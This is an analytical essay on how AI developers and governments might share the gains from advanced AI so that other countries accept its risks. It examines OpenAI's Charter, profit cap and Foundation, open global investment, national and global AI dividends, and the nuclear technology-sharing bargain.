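The two-group example gives a rough idea of what C might be. A catastrophe lowers the developer country's welfare by 6 units and success raises it by 2.3, so C is about 2.6. Two such countries could keep an agreement to pause without any sharing, but each would race if it expected the other to. To make pausing the better choice whether or not the other country races, the winner would have to give its rival about a third of the prize, measured in welfare, or give third countries about 71%. Under log utility, giving up 71% of the welfare gain means giving up about 89% of the money.

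The models differ mainly in what happens when a state holds back. In *Strategic Preemption*, its rival deploys immediately, so holding back doesn't reduce the danger. That seems too pessimistic for most of a race, when the leader's own speed largely determines how dangerous the most advanced systems are. Fudenberg and Koh also find that danger can restrain competitors. In their model of two firms, racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low. Racing and restraint are both equilibria at intermediate levels of risk, and racing is no longer an equilibrium when the risk is high. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. *Strategic Preemption* may better describe the last stage of a race, when a rival is about to deploy and holding back can no longer prevent it.

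### Money and control

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates the value of surviving from the value of strategic control, which is the advantage a country has when its AI is ahead. In Gan's example, a pause that both countries keep is worth 2.5 to each, but secretly advancing while the other waits is worth 3.2. To deter this, inspectors would need about a 32% chance of catching the cheating country in time. More monitoring is needed as computing power increases and a cheating country can catch up faster.

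If the losing country were sure to receive about 22% of the value of control, cheating would be worth no more than keeping the agreement. Giving third countries half of that value, whoever won, would have the same effect. Either arrangement would remove the need for inspectors to deter cheating, at least in this example.

However, a country may not be able to share strategic control by paying out money. A share of company profits would do little to reassure a government that fears a rival's military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner would get a decisive strategic advantage. If they are right, more of the prize is commercial, and sharing profits could do more to slow the race. Otherwise, a rival would still have a strong reason to race even if the developer country gave away most of its AI income.

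## OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, made two promises in 2018 that matter to other countries. It would use powerful AI for everyone's benefit, and it would stop competing if a sufficiently careful competitor was about to build it first. The first promise later took the form of a limit on investors' profits, and then of a charity whose interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. Enough of the charity's spending is now public to show how much has reached people outside the United States.

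### The Charter

In its Charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI here means autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. OpenAI commits to using any influence it gains over AGI for the good of everyone, and to avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power". It also accepts a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, meaning it must put humanity's interests first.

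OpenAI gave no sum, date or list of recipients. A government therefore could not calculate its risk cutoff from the Charter, because it would not know what transfer to expect.

OpenAI's promise about racing is more specific. If a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with the project and start helping it. OpenAI would typically do this if the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. In the race models, the leader has no reason to hurry once the follower gives up. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough, and a Chinese laboratory might find it hard to qualify.

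OpenAI's language has become looser since then. According to Fortune (2026), the company changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years, and the 2025 version no longer mentions safety. OpenAI says its goal is the same despite the new wording, and it still discusses safety on its website. A comparison by Index.vn found that OpenAI's 2026 principles contain fewer commitments about its own conduct and more suggestions for everyone else. In another restatement, OpenAI promises to distribute the benefits "as widely as possible", but again gives no figure.

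### The profit cap

OpenAI first put numbers on its promise in March 2019. It was then a nonprofit and expected to need billions of dollars for computing power, so it set up a company that could take investors' money while the nonprofit kept control. The company limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and expected to set lower limits for later investors (OpenAI, 2019). Any profit above the limits would belong to the nonprofit. Under the 100-times limit, an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion (Chicago Booth, *Profit or Purpose?*).

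Like the Windfall Clause, the cap would have paid out only after extraordinary success. But the nonprofit would have received everything above the limits, whereas a firm under the illustrative clause keeps at least half of its profit in every bracket. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote at the time that "all but a fraction" of the value would return to the world.

OpenAI negotiated a separate profit cap with each investor, according to the blog post *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”*. In 2021 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the cap was down to a single-digit multiple of the investment, apparently for new investors. The press reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, but OpenAI had not acknowledged this when the post appeared. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would reach about 620 times by 2035. If the company's profits grew more slowly than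 the caps, the nonprofit might never have received anything.

### Shares instead of a cap

OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. All the owners now hold ordinary shares, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes. Microsoft received about 27%, the Foundation received about 26%, and employees and other investors hold the rest. The Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors.

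Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs both boards, put the Foundation's shares at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone*. The Foundation will get more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI did not publish the amount, but *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, in the AI industry newsletter Obsolete, cites a report that the extra shares could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company's value reached $5 trillion.

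To compare the shares with the cap, we need to know how much investors could have taken before they hit their limits. OpenAI never published this total, and Levine (2025), in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*, notes that different investors had claims on different parts of the profits. We can make a rough guess from Microsoft's investment of about $13.8 billion. If Microsoft's limit was ten times that amount, and it took about half of all payouts until it reached the limit, investors and employees together would have received about $270 billion. If every limit then rose by 20% a year for ten years, the total would be about $1.7 trillion.

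The table treats the company's value as all the money it will ever pay its owners, in today's dollars. It leaves out any small share the nonprofit might have received before investors reached their limits.

| Company's value | Nonprofit's part under the cap, limits fixed | Nonprofit's part under the cap, limits raised for ten years | Foundation's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $230 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
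| $1 trillion | $730 billion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $3.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion, plus any extra shares |

The nonprofit would receive more under the cap on investors' returns than from its 26% stake if the company is worth enough. That threshold is about $365 billion if the cap's limits are fixed and $2.3 trillion if they rise. New investors complicate the comparison because they would have added claims ahead of the nonprofit's under the cap, and they now dilute its stake.

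Even the larger sums would hardly change the risk that other countries would accept. $1.3 trillion divided among eight billion people is a one-time payment of about $160 each. That payment would yield $8 a year if invested at 5%, which would raise the non-developer countries' cutoff in the two-group example by about 0.03 percentage points. The $4.7 trillion would raise it by about 0.1 percentage points.

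The difference matters only if the company grows far beyond $5 trillion. In the extreme case where OpenAI earned the developer country's whole gain as profit, a foundation that owned 26% of the company and paid everyone in the world equally would send about 25% of the gain abroad, and the other countries' cutoff would rise to about 11%. Under the cap, the nonprofit's share would have kept growing with the profits. It would have been between two-thirds and 95% at $5 trillion, and the cutoffs in the example meet when the nonprofit's share is about 68%. On paper, then, the nonprofit's share under the cap would have been large enough to close the gap between countries, while the 26% stake is too small.

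### Whether the nonprofit got a fair price

OpenAI argues that shares are valuable now, while the cap might never have paid the nonprofit anything. Taylor says that the Foundation has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The Foundation can sell shares or borrow against them without waiting for investors to reach their limits. Altman added that the cap had made sense when a single company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. If he is right, no company will earn enough for the cap to matter, so the nonprofit gave up little.

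A nonprofit can also gain by taking a smaller share of a more valuable company. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* gives the example of a company that is worth $30 billion under awkward nonprofit control and would be worth $100 billion without it. If the nonprofit trades full ownership for a 40% share of the company without that control, its holding rises from $30 billion to $40 billion.

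It was never clear what the nonprofit owned. When OpenAI began planning the change in 2024, valuation experts could not say whether the nonprofit's claim was worth closer to $1 billion or $100 billion, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*. Rose Chan Loui, who directs the nonprofit law programme at UCLA, inferred from a tax filing that the nonprofit probably had a right to no more than half of future profits. If that was a hard limit, the nonprofit would have received at most $2.5 trillion under the cap in the last row of the table, still nearly twice what the shares would pay.

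The value of the nonprofit's stake more than tripled during the negotiations. Reports in 2024 put it at $37.5 billion. By September 2025, Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, was promising more than $100 billion, and the final figure was $130 billion. Nearly all of the increase came from the company's value rising from $157 billion to about $500 billion, as the stake grew only from 24% to 26% of the company.

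Critics think 26% was far too little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history, argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. He thought control of the company was worth 20% to 40%, before counting any profits above the cap. Obsolete argues that the limits affected investors only if OpenAI did extremely well, so investors would hardly have fought to remove them unless they thought that was possible. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, doubted that a limit of 100 times the investment was stopping OpenAI from raising money.

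The critics seem to be right about the cap's value on paper. Suppose OpenAI had a 10% chance of being worth $5 trillion and a 90% chance of being worth $300 billion. On average, the Foundation's shares would be worth $200 billion, not counting the extra ones, while the cap would be worth $500 billion with fixed limits or $330 billion with rising ones. The shares would be the better deal only if the chance of OpenAI honouring the cap was below 40% with fixed limits or 60% with rising ones.

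But OpenAI dropped the cap after less than seven years, with the agreement of the board of the nonprofit that was supposed to benefit from it. People who doubted in 2019 that OpenAI would keep the promise were right. Shares are harder to cancel than the cap was, so the Foundation may now have a more dependable claim to less money. People in other countries still can't be sure that the Foundation will spend its money on them.

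### Who has received anything

The nonprofit gave away very little for most of its history. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI moved its work into the new company, as The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* reports. OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 lists $7.6 million in grants. An advisory board that included the labour leader Dolores Huerta later recommended giving the nonprofit significantly more resources, according to Fortune (2026).

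At the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in shares and another $26.8 billion in rights to shares. That year it gave more than 200 organisations a total of about $41 million, roughly 0.02% of what it owned. These figures are in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). For comparison, Brockman testified in May 2026 that his personal stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

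Almost all of the money OpenAI's foundation gave in 2025 went to US nonprofits. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) counts 208 recipients across the United States, working on causes such as AI literacy and mental health support for veterans. Subtracting their $40.5 million from the year's total leaves at most about $1 million for other recipients, and that difference could be entirely due to rounding.

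Spending rose sharply in 2026. In March, Taylor promised at least $1 billion over the following year in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. By early December, the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese news brief, Eastmoney's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份* (2026).

The OpenAI Foundation spread its money differently in two of that year's programmes. In October it gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits in 35 American states and Washington, D.C., an average of about $307,000 each. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists them all. One, the Nashville Jazz Workshop, plans to make its concert archive searchable. A month earlier the Foundation had announced $60 million over three years, or 60 cents per farmer, to bring weather and crop disease forecasts to 100 million small farmers in South Asia,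 Southeast Asia and East Africa.

Sixty cents may buy quite a lot here, because a forecast costs little to copy. The OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) cites randomised trials in which farmers who received timely forecasts changed what and when they planted, which can raise their incomes. If a forecast raised a person's consumption by 1%, it would be worth about $60 a year at the incomes in the two-group example. The farmers receive a service rather than cash, and the money goes to six organisations, including the University of Chicago and the University of California, Berkeley.

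Grants like these don't make anyone more willing to accept the risk of a future AI. The farmers get their forecasts whether or not OpenAI builds something more powerful, so the benefit appears on both sides of the cutoff formula. Only a share that depends on the new AI succeeding can raise the cutoff. Today's grants do give other governments some evidence about where later money might go.

So far that evidence is not very encouraging. The farming programme is 6% of the $1 billion the Foundation approved in 2026, though the Foundation may have made other grants for work abroad, so the share going abroad could be higher. If OpenAI earned the developer country's entire gain and the Foundation spent only 6% of its 26% share in other countries, those countries' cutoff would be about 2%, compared with 11% if the Foundation paid everyone in the world equally.

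### The $25 billion pledge

The Foundation's largest promise is $25 billion for curing diseases and what it calls AI resilience. This is about 15% of its assets at the end of 2025, or roughly $3 for each person alive. In December 2025 it had not said how quickly it would spend the money, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). The $1 billion promised for the next year includes early payments towards the pledge. Even if all of that $1 billion counted towards it, the Foundation would need 25 years at that rate to fulfil the pledge.

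American law does not require the OpenAI Foundation to give its money away faster. Private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which for the Foundation would be more than $8 billion. But it has filed its taxes as a public charity, and public charities have no such minimum. Nearly all of its wealth is also in OpenAI, which has not yet sold shares to the public. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially to do so in June 2026. A listing would make the Foundation's shares easier to sell.

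Sharing health benefits could be a good way to bring countries' cutoffs closer together, since longer lives can raise a country's cutoff more than money does. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million in grants for open scientific data. One project, OpenADMET, will measure how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules, because bad predictions of this are a common reason drugs fail. Another, CTD Commons, will try to obtain and publish the regulatory files of abandoned drugs so that later researchers can learn from them. Scientists in Kenya could use such data as freely as scientists in California, but Kenyan patients will benefit only if someone uses it to develop a treatment, makes the treatment at an affordable price and delivers it.

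AI resilience, by contrast, could reduce the danger itself. It includes defences against biological threats, independent tests of AI models and research on preventing safety failures. If this work lowered the chance of a global catastrophe, people everywhere would benefit, even if they received no money.

### The power to delay a model

The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states and could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. They allowed it on conditions, most of which concern control. The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding matters of safety and security. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The Foundation can use the company's models and research.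 It must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before accepting any limit on its powers.

The committee may matter more to other countries than the shares do, because it can delay a dangerous model, which lowers the risk they face. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, finds this encouraging but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted.

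The campaign also doubts that the nonprofit is independent enough. When the restructuring took effect, the same people sat on both boards, except for Kolter, who sat only on the nonprofit's, so directors would have to overrule a company they were also running. The agreement required a second director who was not on the company's board within a year, and the OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026 that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had joined its board. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that other charities have raised similar concerns.

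None of the conditions that Obsolete lists sets a minimum for grants or reserves money for people abroad. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune that he had secured concessions on charitable assets and safety, and a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California. He and Delaware's attorney general answer to voters in their own states. A farmer in Bangladesh is among the people OpenAI promised to benefit, but has no practical way to make either official act.

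### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, separates control from money. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. The trust can therefore push for caution, but it has no profits to distribute. Any money would come from the company's planned 5% fund. OpenAI's Foundation has both a larger stake and the power to choose directors. This arrangement is stronger in principle, if the Foundation really is independent.

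Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At a valuation of $1 trillion, the pledge would amount to $8 billion for every 1% of the company they own. They can choose the recipients, and other countries have no claim on the money. While Anthropic is making operating losses, the founders would have to sell shares to fund these gifts.

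Google DeepMind has no comparable arrangement. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the laboratory's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure before Google ended the talks in 2021. DeepMind's profits belong to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and no outside charity has a fixed share of them. DeepMind has still benefited other countries through AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Researchers anywhere can use AlphaFold's free database of more than 200 million structures. Google chose to release the database but has made no similar commitment about its future profits.

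## Shareholdings and a global AI dividend

A country that doubts a laboratory's promises could buy shares in the laboratory. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that anyone in the world should be able to buy shares in the companies that build AGI, while the companies stay under the laws of their home country. Other proposals would pay an AI dividend, a regular sum from a fund that owns shares or collects taxes. Shareholders already have a legal claim on future profits, whereas for a dividend somebody must pay for the fund and decide who qualifies.

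### How open global investment would work

In Bostrom's fullest example, one American company leads the development of AGI and sells its shares on the stock market. Individuals, pension funds and foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could buy them, up to a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. The shares open to everyone would carry one vote each, but the company might reserve shares with ten or a thousand votes for its founders and for citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI. The American government would still set safety standards, and could block a dangerous product or halt development.

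The model would also work with several competing companies, which is closer to the present situation. In a preface to a later version, Bostrom calls it "basically the status quo". He would like ownership to be wider and more secure, and he wants to discourage governments from nationalising AI.

Bostrom expects property law to be more dependable than an organisation created for AGI, because courts and investors have long experience with it and many powerful people rely on it. A new treaty organisation could take years to set up. It would have to keep secrets while employing staff from nearly 200 countries, and the companies and governments that now control AI might refuse to join.

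He also argues that open investment would be fairer than a national project. If Americans owned an AI project equally among themselves, 95.8% of the world's people would own nothing. He measures inequality of ownership with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 when one person owns everything. The national project would score about 0.96, while he estimates global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. This small difference matters little for the gap in risk cutoffs, since someone in Malawi who owns no shares receives nothing under either arrangement.

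### What it would cost to buy in

Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but thinks they would probably have even less under the realistic alternatives. Governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for these people, and poor countries could tax the dividends of their richer citizens.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026), a press release from US Senator Bernie Sanders's office, values a 50% stake in the largest American AI companies at about $7 trillion. At that valuation, all their shares would cost roughly $14 trillion. In the two-group example, the cutoffs are equal when 65% of the developer country's gain goes abroad. If these companies earned that whole gain as profit, people elsewhere could secure 65% of it by buying 65% of the shares, for about $1,200 per person. That is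 a fifth of their average yearly consumption in the example, but more than many people in the poorest countries earn in a year.

Buyers of shares pay for what they get, so the purchase isn't a transfer. They gain only if the companies do better than the share price implies. In the example, the companies would do far better, since the gain is about $115 trillion a year, eight times the price of all the shares. The price is probably so low because investors doubt that such a boom will happen, or that shareholders would keep the profits if it did.

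Owning shares in AI companies also increases what a country loses by refusing AI. A government that had invested a fifth of a year's consumption in these companies would lose much of that money if the world decided to stop developing AI. The highest catastrophic risk it would accept would rise, partly because successful AI had become more valuable to it and partly because it would lose more by going without AI.

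Some buyers' interests may differ from their country's. Bostrom considers it an advantage that foreign political and business leaders could own shares, since they would then oppose any attempt to seize the company. But a minister with a large personal holding might accept a risk on behalf of citizens who own no shares. The minister's cutoff could approach the developer's 28% while the citizens' cutoff stayed at 1.2%.

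### What the host government can take back

Foreign shareholders depend on the company's home government, which can tax the profits, restrict sales abroad or take the company over. An American committee that reviews foreign investment can block a purchase or limit the buyer's votes and access to information. Bostrom thinks AGI companies may be more tempting to seize than arms manufacturers, because they could earn enormous profits while employing few people and putting many others out of work.

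His simplest safeguards are public pledges, laws and treaties against nationalisation and punitive taxes. The company could also build data centres in other countries, whose governments could seize them if the United States broke its promises. His most drastic idea is to give several countries cryptographic keys, which they would use to send regular signals to data centres in the United States. If too few signals arrived, the data centres would stop. It would take two-thirds of the key holders to stop them, so no country could do it alone.

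Those keys would give other countries real power, which they could also use against a project they considered too dangerous. But the American government seems very unlikely to allow the keys in systems it regards as vital to national security.

Ordinary property rights have failed to protect foreign governments' assets in a crisis before. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. Even if the freeze was justified, China would have to consider that its American shares might be frozen too in a conflict over AI. Domestic owners also face political risk. AFP's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed its conflict with the Trump administration among the risks to investors.

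Bostrom hopes shareholdings would make rival countries less desperate to race, although he says the effect today is certainly too small to make them abandon their own projects. The *Strategic Preemption* model supports his caution. Without sharing, the model's two states would race to deploy AI once it was worth 1.2. If the losing state owned 20% of the winner's AI, that threshold would rise to 2.0, but the leader would still expect a loss from deploying unless the AI was worth about 24.

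### Who owns the laboratories now

Several governments already hold stakes in AI companies through investment funds. MGX, a fund backed by Abu Dhabi's government, bought into OpenAI in 2024. Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority bought into Anthropic in 2025. MGX and the state funds of Qatar and Oman also invested in Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which merged with his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The companies have not generally published how much each fund owns. The United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Oman and Singapore together have about 25 million people, or 0.3% of the world's population.

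Foreign companies also hold stakes. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, owned about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025. *Anthropic raises $65 billion, nears $1T valuation ahead of IPO* (2026) lists the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix among the investors in Anthropic's May 2026 funding round.

Two stock market listings in 2026 made ownership of AI much more open. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it listed, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). It set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). People abroad can now buy shares in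 either company if they have the money and a broker that trades in New York. Foreigners can also buy into some Chinese AI, because the developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

Anthropic's listing spread its profits more widely than its control. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the general vote. That vote elects three of the seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. Public investors therefore can't choose a director without the founders' agreement, however many shares they buy. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but their shares carry no general vote. An arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bought the same kind of shares in a private sale alongside the listing.

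Countries can also own part of a laboratory indirectly. Norway's government fund holds more than 1% of both Amazon and Google's parent company, which own shares in Anthropic. The fund's indirect stake in Anthropic is therefore worth at least $4 billion, or about $750 for each Norwegian. Norway could afford this because it had saved its oil revenue for decades.

### Dividends that stop at the border

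Sanders's bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would impose a one-time tax of 50%, payable in shares. The tax would apply to companies with AI revenue of at least $200 million a year, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). If a company later issued more shares, the government would get half of those too. The shares would go into a national fund that would pay out 5% of its value each year. Sanders's office estimates this payout at more than $1,000 for everyone in America.

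Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block decisions that hurt Americans. Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down. If the commissioners slowed it down for safety reasons, people in every country would face less danger, including those who received no money.

For foreign investors, however, the bill is an example of the risk Bostrom describes. A fund that took half of each company would halve every other shareholder's claim, including Norway's and Qatar's. Axios reports that members of the Trump administration were already discussing milder versions.

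OpenAI's charitable foundation already owns about a quarter of the company. In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, with part of the starting money coming from AI companies. The fund would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns to American citizens, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder quotes the paper's statement that the solutions "must ultimately be global", but the payments it describes are national. Sam Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* also proposed paying only Americans.

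A national dividend could widen the gap between countries' cutoffs. The two-group example assumes that everyone in the developer country shares the gain equally. If most Americans gained little from AI, their cutoffs would be close to those of people abroad, and they might vote for caution. A national dividend would raise Americans' cutoffs but not those of people abroad.

Countries without a leading laboratory can set up funds too. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British member of parliament Liam Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the profits when public money, infrastructure or data helped a private company succeed. Byrne notes that 315 more data-centre projects had applied to connect to the British grid. The money would stay in Britain, but other governments could use the same method to claim a share of AI profits without waiting for a developer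 to promise one.

How much a country could get this way depends on what it has to offer. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) suggest that India might demand better terms because it is OpenAI's second-largest market. A small country with few customers and an unreliable power supply would have little to bargain with. Wiaterek and Snoeij also warn that sharing on the developers' terms tends to reinforce the power of the United States and China.

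### A dividend for everyone

The Windfall Trust began as a proposal for a fund that would belong to all of humanity. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, researched a design in which AI companies would give a small part of their wealth to the fund, which would pay the poorest people first. The Windfall Trust publishes research and essays, and Deric Cheng now describes it as a nonprofit guiding society through the economic transition to AI.

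One of its founding researchers, Anna Yelizarova, sets out three possible sources of money for a global dividend in *The Missing Institution*. The fund could own shares in AI companies and their suppliers, which the companies would find harder to evade than a promise to share profits. But it would have to buy the shares early and guess which companies would do well. AI laboratories could instead require businesses that automated many jobs to pay into the fund in return for access to advanced AI, though competing laboratories would all have to insist on this. Governments could also tax the gains from AI and send part of the revenue to the fund, although Yelizarova expects them to find this hard to coordinate.

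Existing dividends differ in how well the law protects them. Alaska usually pays each resident between $1,000 and $2,000 a year from its oil fund, but the state can reduce or pause the payments in a budget crisis. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays each member between $3,000 and $6,000 twice a year from its casino revenue, and tribal law protects the payments.

In both cases the recipients belong to the community that runs the fund. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that a basic income gives citizens only very limited control over the capital behind it, though they can still vote. People abroad would have no vote if an American government decided to cut their dividend. The promise of a dividend would be more credible if the fund owned its shares outright, under rules that no single country could change.

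Giving the shares themselves to poor people creates a different problem, because they may sell them for too little. Yelizarova describes how Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state companies after the Soviet Union fell. Many needed cash and didn't understand the market, so they sold cheaply to brokers, and a few very rich people ended up owning the companies.

Recipients may also distrust their own governments. For *Built on Shared Knowledge*, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Windfall Trust asked 1,041 people in 64 countries how a global AI fund should work. In the survey, 67% chose cash sent straight to individuals, while only 9% favoured government grants or better public services. Nearly half worried about corruption in the fund. Yet when asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services and 10% chose cash. The Collective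 Intelligence Project suspects that people want the services but don't trust governments to provide them. All the respondents had reliable internet access and two-thirds were under 35, so the results are weak evidence of what the poorest people want, though 64% of respondents wanted the fund to reach the poorest first.

Several other groups support a global dividend but have no money to pay one. Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* proposes a worldwide counterpart to Sanders's fund. In the AI Pledge for Humanity, more than 1,000 signatories, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, promise to invest part of their AI earnings in making a dividend possible, but the pledge sets no amount.

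### What a 10% stake would pay

A fund that owned 10% of Anthropic at its listing value of $1.5 trillion would hold shares worth $150 billion. If it paid out 4% of that a year, it would distribute $6 billion. The table compares this fund with Sanders's much larger one, using populations of 340 million for the United States and eight billion for the world.

| Fund | Total paid each year | Per person, paying only Americans | Per person, paying everyone in the world |
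|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of Anthropic, paying out 4% | $6 billion | $18 | $0.75 |
| Sanders's $7 trillion fund, paying out 5% | $350 billion | $1,030 | $44 |

In the two-group example, paying each person outside the developer country 75 cents a year would raise their cutoff by 0.003 percentage points, and $44 a year would raise it only from 1.2% to 1.3%. For the two groups' cutoffs to meet, each person outside the developer country would have to receive about $9,750 a year, 13,000 times as much as 75 cents.

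These figures use today's share prices, and the shares would be worth far more after an AI boom. Suppose the laboratory earned the developer country's whole gain as profit and investors valued it at 25 times its yearly profit. A 4% payout would then pass on the fund's full share of the profits. Everyone in the world would receive about $1,440 a year, and the non-developer countries' cutoff would rise to about 6%.

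If those countries thought they had only a 50% chance of being paid, their cutoff would be less than 4%. It would stay at 1.2% if the fund paid only Americans.

No laboratory has offered people abroad a stake close to the 68% that would make the cutoffs equal. Anthropic says its new public benefit fund and earlier pledges would together commit roughly 20% of its shares to public benefit, according to EconoTimes. In the same boom, sharing the profits from a 20% stake equally among everyone alive would raise the other countries' cutoff to about 9%, but Anthropic has not promised to distribute the profits this way.

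## Access to technology in return for safety rules

Governments could share AI only with countries that adopt safety rules for it, whereas a dividend requires nothing of its recipients. If the rules also applied to the countries that develop AI, the deal could lower the risk that everyone faces as well as raise the risk that other countries would accept. Governments made a similar bargain over nuclear technology, and several proposals for AI borrow from it.

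### The nuclear bargain

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with other countries. The United States began supplying research reactors and training foreign scientists. In 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to promote peaceful uses and to check that nobody diverted material to weapons.

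Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which governments began signing in 1968, countries that had not tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promised never to acquire one and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed other members to help them develop it if they could. Under Article V, they would get the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers at the time hoped to use to dig canals and harbours, as cheaply as possible. Article VI committed all members to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

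These countries also had security reasons to sign. The preamble to the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), records the members' belief that the spread of nuclear weapons would seriously increase the danger of nuclear war. A country without nuclear weapons was safer if its neighbours had none either, so many countries might have signed without any offer of technology.

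The IAEA has provided technology on a small scale. Its Technical Cooperation Fund, which supports projects such as cancer treatment and crop breeding, had a target of €96 million for 2024, or just over one cent for each person outside the United States. According to the IAEA, 111 of its 177 members paid their full share that year, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing.

The IAEA's expenses came to €747.8 million that year. It reports that its transfers to partners in development projects rose by €3.8 million, or 4.0%. This implies that the transfers were roughly €100 million, or 13% of total expenses. Members must help pay for inspections through their regular dues, but payments to the Technical Cooperation Fund are voluntary.

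Countries could also buy the technology. During the Cold War, American and Soviet commercial interests competed to sell nuclear power to developing countries, as *America First Meets Safety First* recounts. Even so, only about 30 countries have nuclear power stations today.

No country ever received a peaceful nuclear explosion under Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States ended its programme to develop such explosions in 1977, and a 1996 treaty that has not yet come into force would ban all nuclear explosions. Disarmament has made more progress, with the world's stock of warheads falling from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises still have their weapons and have set no date for giving them up. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed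 state has joined.

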